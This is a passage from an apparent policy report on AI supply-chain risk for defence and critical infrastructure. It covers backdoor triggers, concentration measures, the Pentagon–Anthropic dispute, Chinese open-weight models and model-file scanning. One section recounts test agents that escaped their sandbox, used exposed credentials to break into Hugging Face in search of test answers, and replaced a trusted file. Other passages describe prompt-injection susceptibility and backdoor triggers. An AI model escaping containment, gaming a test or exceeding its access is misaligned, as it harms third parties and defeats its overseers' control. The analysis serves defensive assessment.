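Classified networks block some of the usual routes of attack. A computer with no internet connection cannot download a counterfeit package from the internet, and malicious code on it has trouble sending data out. A model on such a network is also more like a downloaded file than an ordinary hosted model. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model already in use. To change the model, the company had to train a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving it.

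A backdoor already in the model file would still enter the agency's classified network, and its trigger could too. An imagery model examines pictures of the adversary's territory, so someone who expects a satellite overhead could paint the trigger pattern on a roof. The agency would then bring the trigger into the network itself by loading the image.

Closed networks also slow repairs. Courtney reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, and that the Army needs a separate approval to move a model from its office network into the field. Suppose an imagery model does half the work of searching for missile launchers (d = 0.5), and analysts never check 90% of the areas it passes over (a = 0.9). If staff take 60 days to notice a compromise and another 150 to get a replacement approved, the exposure is 0.5 × 0.9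 × 210, or about 95 days. Cutting approval to 30 days would reduce the exposure to about 41 days. Keeping an older, already approved model ready to switch on within a day would reduce it to about 27, if the older model does not have the same backdoor.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 tells the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Faster deployment helps when a known fault needs fixing, but each new model could also introduce a compromise, and testers would have less time to find it.

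GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reports that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce weapons and other goods for the Pentagon, and that the department's efforts to trace them have revealed little about the vast majority. The government's main procurement database rarely shows where goods were made. Some defence officials told GAO that contractors already had this information, while others thought collecting it would cost too much or that suppliers would refuse to share it. The Pentagon had not tested either view. In January 2026 it expected to act on all three of GAO's recommendations by June, but GAO still lists them as open. The review covered physical goods and their country of origin. Tracing a model is probably harder, since a model file does not come from a factory and anyone can rename it.

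OMB's reporting rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from public AI inventories, and GAO had to choose its defence examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Hiding which models an agency depends on makes an attacker's work harder, but it can also prevent two agencies from discovering that they rely on the same base model. A foreign intelligence service that has broken into the supplier may know that both agencies use its model.

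### What GAO found about AI purchases

GAO's April review examined 13 purchases in depth, four of them at the Pentagon, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. GAO chose them for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is.

GAO reports that members of Congress and others had raised concerns about flawed training data, but its review makes no finding on whether vendors' data is sound. The nearest evidence comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where officials expected a model that assesses storm damage to be less accurate in regions missing from its training images. They knew this about the data because they had worked with the vendor, but they did not record it for future buyers.

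The finding on expertise is firmer. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble getting access to data scientists, software engineers and other specialists. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to decide how to compare vendors' bids. Another team, which buys software to detect intruders on government networks, was delayed because it lacked data scientists and security experts. The shortage matters for the first steps of an assessment because an AI bill of materials is of little use to an office where nobody can tell whether the entries make sense.

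All five agencies also found testing difficult, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no well-defined, universal tests for AI existed yet. To get Maven quickly, the Pentagon first paid for it without clear written requirements, and then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Maven's managers added performance measures to later contracts, and they now try out several vendors on small contracts before committing to a large one. This also gives the agency a second supplier it already knows.

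### The rules

The main statute is the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The table is based on Courtney's account of its AI provisions.

| Section | Requirement | Use against a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days | Must address model tampering, malicious model files and supply chain attacks |
| 1513 | A framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI | Extends existing schemes, including the one that certifies defence contractors' cyber security |
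| 1515 | AI content in mandatory cyber security training | Helps staff recognise a problem |
| 1533 | A team, by June 2026, to develop standards and tests for AI models | Could give the services a common test |
| 1534 | Closed environments for trying out AI | Lets staff test a model before it reaches a working network |

Section 1513 may matter most because it could put security duties on the vendor, who knows how the model was made. The 180-day deadline for the policy passed in June 2026, so a contractor or auditor can reasonably ask the Pentagon for it.

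In 2025 the department's chief information officer published a guide to applying the ordinary cyber security process to AI systems. That May, the National Security Agency and its partners advised organisations to sign training data digitally and track where it comes from. A department manual on testing AI requires the government to use test data independent of the contractor's training data. Such data should reveal a model that has only memorised its examples, and perhaps crude poisoning, but probably not a backdoor.

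Courtney objects that each service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy has no duty to read the results before testing the same model for ships. Courtney proposes a joint certificate that all three services would accept. This would save time and let the few specialists concentrate on one thorough evaluation, but a backdoor that this evaluation missed would then enter every service. Separate tests protect against this only if they differ, so a sensible compromise might be to share the routine results and let each service add a few tests of its own.

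Other rules ban suppliers by name. The Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems but allows some waivers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work. A ban by name is simple to enforce if the model keeps its name, but a third party can train a new model from DeepSeek's and rename it. If a contractor builds on that model, the only trace of its origin may be an optional tag on a model hub, which the third party could have left out.

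### What became of the 2021 advice

CSET's 2021 brief advised the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to list the components that critical systems use most and to keep a repository of versions known to be good. There is little public evidence that they did this for models or datasets, although intelligence agencies have funded research on detecting backdoors.

The department already has some of the necessary tools and records. The Air Force's Iron Bank stores software packages that the department has scanned and approved. It is close to the repository that Lohn wanted, but for code. The Army's Project Linchpin provides shared tools for developing and testing models. The classified list that GAO consulted covers AI activities but not their components. In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered every part of the department to hand over a catalogue of its data within 30 days. He wanted more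 people to be able to use the data, but an assessor could start from the same catalogues to find out which datasets many models share.

In April 2026, nearly five years after the brief, Courtney was still recommending a standard for AI bills of materials and counted the lack of one among the gaps that neither the memorandum nor the act had filled. A secret list may exist, but if so, the program managers for whom Courtney wrote apparently cannot rely on it.

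### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented case of a military losing an AI supplier began with a dispute over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Built In reports that Anthropic was for a long time the only AI company serving their classified work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

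On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to give way, threatening otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

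He relied on two laws, which two courts reviewed separately. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Among other things, manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
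| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. At a hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026).

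Anthropic replied that it could not reach a deployed model. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had stated openly and could not enforce technically. The company did not consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation abroad.

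In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and that agencies were later discussing how to use Mythos. Both facts were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

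The appeals court in Washington took a broader view of risk. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree.

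An assessor's judgement depends largely on whether a change is hidden. A supplier compromises a system if it secretly trains its next model to fail in wartime, but not if it openly refuses certain uses, even though the customer may lose the function. The government produced no evidence of such secret training. At a hearing in March, it conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, though S&P Global reports that an audit was under way.

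The majority's point about future versions still has some force, since testers might well miss a backdoor in a new model. But it applies to every company that trains models for the Pentagon. Replacing Claude with a rival's model lowers the risk only if the rival is less likely to tamper with its product or to let someone else do so.

### Losing a supplier

Losing a supplier is a second kind of exposure. The unchecked share of outputs, a, plays no part in it, because a missing model produces no outputs and everyone notices at once. A rough measure is

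exposure to loss = d × (1 − b) × (r − w),

where d is again the share of the function that depends on the model, b the share of the model's work that staff or a backup could take over, r the days needed to get a replacement working, and w the days for which the old supplier keeps serving after giving notice. If w is at least as long as r, the exposure is zero. The values below are invented.

| | d | b | r (days) | w (days) | Exposure to loss (days) |
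|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, no notice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Imagery model, no notice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 0 | 45 |
| Imagery model, 90 days' notice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 90 | 18 |
| Imagery model, 180 days' notice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 180 | 0 |

An assessor should not add this figure to the exposure from a compromise, because an analyst with a corrupted model may see no reason to search the pictures by hand, which an analyst with no model would know to do.

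The 2026 dispute gives some evidence about r and w. Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. The General Services Administration suspended it on the day of the president's order, the Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These dates show how fast an agency can switch a model off, which is much easier than replacing it. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". With an existing inventory, the department would already have known its dependencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

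On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Officials had called the company an unacceptable threat, yet they allowed its model to stay in use for up to six months, presumably because stopping at once would have done more harm. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported on 25 September that the appeals ruling allowed the department to continue removing Claude, so the work may have run past the deadline.

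This is weak evidence of how long a replacement takes. The California court suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March, which may have made replacement less urgent, although the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. No public record shows when each system lost Claude, what replaced it or whether the work suffered. The evidence does suggest that an office can drop a chatbot in a day and that the Pentagon expected the hardest cases to take months.

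One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that some members would have to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts, and that nobody had explained what to do about work Claude had already helped produce. The Justice Department said the designation under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. A department could therefore still be running code written by Claude after removing the model itself.

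Some ways of reducing exposure to loss also affect the other kind of exposure. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a computer that already has it, but an agency using one has to find and fix faults without a supplier's help. Running two companies' models side by side protects against losing either, but doubles the number of suppliers an attacker could compromise. Keeping the second model tested and approved but switched off avoids most of that added risk. Owning the labelled data also helps, because the agency can use it to train or test a successor. Officials on some of the more established projects told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over owning algorithms.

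The January memorandum could also help. It requires program managers to insist on modular designs, documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help, which should shorten r. It also orders a funding review for military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Commanders may take this as a reason never to practise without AI, but they could satisfy the memorandum and still switch the model off halfway through an exercise to see how much of the work the staff can do themselves.

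## Suppliers that many sectors share

A hospital, a bank and a power company can all depend on the same model, model hub or cloud provider without knowing that they share it. If an assessor rates each sector separately and adds up the results, the total leaves out the extra harm from several sectors failing at once.

Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1% chance a year that a compromised model ruins their forecasts. When one company runs short, its neighbours sell it power and the harm is $1 million. When all ten run short on the same evening, none has power to spare and each suffers $5 million in harm. With ten unrelated models, the expected harm is about 10 × 1% × $1 million, or $100,000 a year. With one shared model, it is 1% × $50 million, or $500,000 a year. A company assessing only its own model would find the same 1% chance in both cases.

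### Where the sharing happens

| Layer | Examples | Who is affected by one compromise | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code frameworks | PyTorch, TensorFlow, NumPy | Everyone who installs the altered version | Important functions that run each version |
| Model hubs | Hugging Face | Everyone who downloads after the change | Models that the operator could get nowhere else |
| Repackagers | Unsloth | Users of their compressed or adapted copies | Models that came from someone other than the developer |
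| Base model families | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Everyone who builds on the altered model | Functions behind each exact file, and behind each developer |
| Hosted model vendors | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | All their customers at once | Functions that call each vendor, directly or through another product |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Every system in the affected data centres | Functions in each provider's region |
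| Telecommunications | National carriers | Anyone who reaches a model or live data over the network | Functions that stop when one carrier fails |

Of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face, the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). An attacker could therefore reach a large share of users by altering very few files.

Many repackagers are individuals or small groups who compress a developer's model to run on cheaper computers and upload the result. Developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. One community account, Unsloth, is the third-largest source of models that others build on, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Someone who took over that account could distribute tampered models to operators who believe they are using Alibaba's or Meta's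 model.

### Communications and information technology

Two of the 16 US sectors, communications and information technology, run most of these layers. A failure in either matters mainly because of its effect on customers. On 8 July 2022, a faulty update at the Canadian carrier Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit card payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services. In July 2024, a bad file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning. Both were accidents and neither involved a machine learning model, but a compromised component could spread by the same routes.

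Carriers use machine learning to predict equipment faults, block fraudulent calls and switch off radio transmitters when few people are using them. An assessor should start with the model that controls the transmitters because it acts on the network directly. A fixed minimum number of active transmitters that the model cannot override would limit the harm it could do, and customers would report a lost signal within minutes.

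Mistakes are harder to notice in models that look for intruders, because nobody complains when the model misses one. In late 2024 the White House said that Chinese government hackers had broken into at least nine US telecom carriers, apparently going unnoticed for many months. There seems to be no public record of which outside models carriers and cloud companies use.

Software companies can also pass on a compromise through the code they write. If their programmers use a coding assistant built on a compromised base model, any flaws it introduces could reach a hospital that doesn't know the assistant was used. The software's component list would probably not mention the assistant, because it is a tool, not part of the product.

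Two suppliers may not be independent of each other. For example, a utility may pay two companies for hosted models that run in the same data centre. A quick way to find such overlaps is to ask which functions would stop if one cloud region or one carrier failed.

### Measuring concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

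A single supplier with 100% scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Suppose five vendors each supply 20% of a sector's demand forecasts. The concentration score, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If four of the vendors build on the same base model and the fifth builds on another, the base models' shares are 80% and 20%, and their score is 80² + 20², or 6,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated, which is five for the vendors and about 1.5 for the base models.

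The score also depends on what counts as the same model. If two of the four vendors use last year's release and two use this year's, the score by exact file is 40² + 40² + 20², or 3,600. That figure suits an attack that replaces one file on a hub. The 6,800 figure is better for an attack by a dishonest employee at the developer, who might alter both releases. An assessor should calculate both scores.

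Shares should measure the service people receive. A forecaster serving two million households should count for more than one serving 20,000, but counting contracts would treat them the same. If a vendor refuses to name its base model, the assessor can give the score as a range. In the example, if the fifth vendor refused, the range would run from 6,800 (its model is different from the others') to 10,000 (its model is the same).

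The registers that European banks must keep are a good source on vendors and cloud providers. The main sources on base models are the lineage field in an AI bill of materials and the optional tags on model hubs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) provides Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, with details of 851,000 models that account for 97.6% of downloads. This history shows what developers around the world download, which may differ greatly from what runs in a waterworks. No public dataset seems to have the information needed to calculate the base model score for any critical sector. A regulator could calculate it by asking each vendor in confidence for the name and hash of its base model.

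### Model families and their countries of origin

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, mostly through Hugging Face, and assigned each to the region where its developer is headquartered.

| Total downloads by | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million | 65 million |
| March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million |

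Most of the Chinese total comes from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 942 million downloads. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives (models that others had trained further or adapted) used Qwen as their base, and 11% used Meta's Llama. These two shares contribute 69² + 11², or 4,882, to the Herfindahl score. The remaining 20% could add at most 400.

A broader count gives a much lower score. A table published by Hugging Face covers every kind of model, including image generators, and counts all derivatives to date. The eight largest accounts, with Meta's two combined, give a score of about 2,300, and including the smaller ones would lower it further. The first figure is the better guide for software that summarises text in a control room, but for a camera that inspects brake parts, an assessor would need a count of image models alone.

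Download counts are a crude measure. Each request for a file counts, so an automated test that runs every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 10,000 machines may add only one. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, over three times Lambert and Brand's total for Qwen up to March. Growth may explain some of the difference, but the two sources probably also counted different things. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, roughly twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted in August. China's lead looks solid, but its exact size is uncertain.

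About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many of these models fit on a single ordinary server, so they are the most likely to end up on a utility's closed network or inside a vendor's equipment.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

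IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes documents that the investigators obtained from three companies. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

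The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only after an outside developer recognised the base model. This is the most worrying of the three examples for critical infrastructure, because programmers may use such a tool to write software for banks and power companies.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, since anyone can adapt and rename one and build it into another product. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco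 research suggesting that models are also hard to trace, because a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models from which a product derives.

According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include funding American open-weight models, requiring an AI bill of materials, testing Chinese models systematically, and barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The bill of materials would have to come first, because without it an agency could enforce the ban only against contractors who disclosed that they were using Chinese models.

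None of the three companies runs a power grid or a hospital, so the examples are weak evidence of how common Chinese models are in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also combine several dangers that an assessor should separate. One is that hackers use Chinese models, which they can do whether or not a bank installs one. Another is that Chinese developers copied American models. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models to train their own.

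Copying may make Chinese and American models less independent than they look. If a bank uses one to check the other, both could make the same mistakes. Copying does not by itself make a model dangerous to its users.

### How much protection do open weights give?

An operator can download an open-weight model, test it without a time limit and run it on a computer with no outside connection. Unlike the supplier of a hosted model, the developer cannot secretly change a copy that the operator already has. The chairmen accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Nobody seems to have publicly shown that a major Chinese developer planted a backdoor in its weights.

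The main reply is that an organisation can have a model's weights without understanding them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, AI supply chains are extremely hard to audit because models contain tens of billions of parameters. Running a model offline doesn't protect against a trigger that arrives in the data it processes. As with backdoors in general, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

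These points apply to American models too. The case for treating Chinese models differently rests mostly on motive and legal power. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a government has motives for sabotage that a software company lacks. The developer's country therefore affects how likely a compromise is. Exposure depends more on whether the operator holds the weights, because an operator that holds them can more easily test the model, freeze a version or go back to an old one.

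Government evaluations have found weaknesses in models, as distinct from backdoors. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested how often agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek obeyed malicious instructions planted in material they were reading, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those using leading American models. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeats this figure (CNAS, 2026). The figure covers models that are now more than a year old. Poorer safety training, rather than sabotage, could explain the result, but either way the weakness matters to an operator whose agent reads email from outside.

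CrowdStrike reported a result in November 2025 that looks more like a trigger. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with severe security flaws in 19% of tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike had no evidence that anyone intended this, and suggested that training the model to follow Communist Party positions might have affected its code as a side effect. An ordinary evaluation would have missed this because few testers would think to mention Tibet. The chairmen similarly warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how these models behave.

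NIST has also called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. This finding concerns what attackers could do with the model and is not evidence that it would harm an operator who used it for something else. CNAS wants the US government to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That may be long enough to measure known weaknesses, but a search for a backdoor would take longer.

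Dependence is a separate problem from sabotage. China can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, but Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep its most sensitive models within the country. Users could then be left with an old version and no fixes. Washington could cause a more sudden loss by ordering companies to remove Chinese models. If the order gave a company three months to replace a model and the work took six, the company would have a gap in service.

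A ban seems reasonable for functions where a model acts without an independent check, because the harm could be severe and nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of a backdoor. A ban covering all federal contract work is harder to justify, because that work includes many harmless tasks, such as summarising meeting notes.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards for the test and intended to keep the agents off the internet.

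According to OpenAI, agents began getting out on 8 July through a flaw in an internal store that supplied them with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production "workers", which process datasets. They also copied four private code repositories and got administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure. Most of this happened between 11 and 13 July.

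Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that the company's servers had processed. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software packages were clean. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

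The agents were looking for test answers, so the incident doesn't show what someone who wanted to alter popular models could have done with the same access. They changed one private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the proposed change was never released. An attacker who got malicious code into the hub's own software might have reached a large share of its users.

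The incident shows how much operators rely on one company's investigation. An operator that had recorded its model's hash in June could download the file again in August and check it against that hash. An operator without a hash or an older copy had to rely on Hugging Face's finding of "no evidence of tampering", which is only as reliable as the company's logs. Even Hugging Face found the cleanup difficult. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because its staff could not always tell the attackers' code from harmless test material.

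Keeping local copies of important models protects an operator if the hub goes down, but the copies need guarding too. OpenAI's internal package store served a similar purpose, and agents escaped through it. They also replaced a trusted file in the store with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran the replacement.

OpenAI was slow to detect the problem despite its resources. A monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to the test but let the test continue. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet. A small utility that expects to notice a compromised component within a week should be able to explain why it would be faster than OpenAI.

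The investigation also gave advocates of open weights a good example. Hugging Face first sent its attack records to commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. A ban that covered such emergency work would need an approved alternative.

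### Weather forecasts and their common archive

AI weather forecasting shows how sectors can share data without sharing a vendor. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services across Europe, began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models in December 2025, using Google DeepMind's GraphCast as a starting point.

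Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and ECMWF's own weather model were all trained on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Five weather companies with equal market shares would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl index of market concentration, but if all five used models trained on ERA5, the score for training data would be 10,000, the maximum.

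A forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which weather services calculate from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. GraphCast predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction to calculate the next six hours, and repeats this until the forecast covers ten days. An attacker could therefore tamper with the archive, which affects the model's parameters, or with today's observations, which affect where the forecast starts.

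Secretly altering the archive would be difficult because researchers around the world use it and many keep copies. Errors can still get in by accident. ERA5's original temperatures for part of the upper atmosphere were too low from 2000 to 2006, and ECMWF issued a corrected version for that period.

Today's observations look like the easier target. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, by searching for small changes to its starting data that would produce a chosen false forecast. By changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, they could make the model predict hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain that were not coming. The changes were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary measurement noise. They compare this to tampering with the data from one of the nearly 100 weather satellites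 used in modern forecasting.

The experiment altered the model's input data. A real attacker would have to alter raw satellite readings without being caught when weather services compare readings from different instruments and reject suspicious ones. That would be difficult, though perhaps less so for a government that runs its own satellites and shares the data.

Electricity companies use weather forecasts to decide how much power to buy, reservoir managers to decide when to release water, airlines to choose routes and fuel loads, commodity traders to price gas, and armed forces to time operations. In simulations, false weather data has made plans for restoring power unworkable. Power companies and gas suppliers normally provide part of each other's backup, but if a forecast wrongly predicted a mild evening, power companies might schedule too few generators while gas suppliers kept too little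 fuel in reserve.

Weather services check every forecast against what happened, so they would probably notice within days or weeks if a model had become generally worse. A single false forecast is harder to catch in time, because it can't be proved false until the storm fails to arrive. A physics-based forecast is a useful check if the problem is in the AI model's parameters, but less so if both forecasts start from the same false observations. A power company can also compare the forecast's starting temperatures with its own thermometers, which would reveal a false reading near its customers but not an invented storm over the ocean.

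## Testing a component before and after it is installed

An operator that knows which components its important functions depend on can test them in the order shown here. The early checks take minutes, while the last one continues for as long as the component is in use.

| Test | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and signature | A file that someone altered or switched after signing | Anything done before signing |
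| Safe file format | A file type that could run code | Backdoors; malicious code supplied alongside the parameters |
| Scanning | Known kinds of malicious code | New kinds; backdoors |
| Isolated loading | Code that misuses the computer during the test | Code that waits; backdoors |
| The operator's own data | Poor performance and crude sabotage | Behaviour whose trigger is not in the data |
| Backdoor search | Some backdoors like those its makers studied | Many others, especially in large language models |
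| Comparison with an independent model | Errors that the two models do not share | Faults common to both |
| Monitoring in use | Odd activity when a trigger arrives | Harm done before anyone reacts |

### Signatures and file formats

To sign a model, its publisher combines the file's hash with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever held the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show what happened to the model before it was signed. If a university group unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data that plants a backdoor, and then signs it, the signature is still valid. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign an altered model.

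Checking the model's signature is still worthwhile because it narrows the list of suspects to people who could reach the file before it was signed or who had the private signing key. The operator should get the public key from somewhere other than the page that supplied the model, since an attacker who controls that page could replace both the model and the key.

The next step is to prefer formats that store only parameters, although Digregorio and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no format can guarantee safe loading. They also compared five model hubs, which differed widely in what they checked. Hugging Face runs ordinary antivirus software, its own check of pickle files and scanners from two security companies. Kaggle publishes no account of scanning users' models for malware and relies mainly on isolation within its own cloud, which does not protect someone who downloads the file. PyTorch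 Hub fetches models from GitHub rather than storing them. An operator should therefore find out what a hub checks before treating its downloads as screened.

### Scanning files and loading them in isolation

A scanner reads a model file without running it and looks for patterns associated with malicious code. Scanning is quick and catches careless attackers, but most scanners depend on rules for particular formats and known attack methods. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face added one company's rule for a flaw in a supposedly safe Keras format after the flaw became public in early 2025. Weeks later, other scanners on the site still did not flag files that exploited it.

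The same paper also tests dynamic analysis, which involves opening the file and monitoring what the computer does. This is hard with ordinary programs because they legitimately do many different things. Models built with the same library do much less, mostly reading their own files and using memory. The researchers ran about 1,600 models, checked each new kind of action by hand and wrote lists of permitted actions for each library, with separate lists for loading a model and running it. Each list has 4 to 21 entries. Any other action, such as contacting a remote server while loading a file from the local disk, raises an alarm.

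The tool detected all 31 test exploits, four of which used a flaw that was not yet public. The researchers had finished the lists before running any of the exploits, so the tool had no rules written for them. They then ran the tool on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious.

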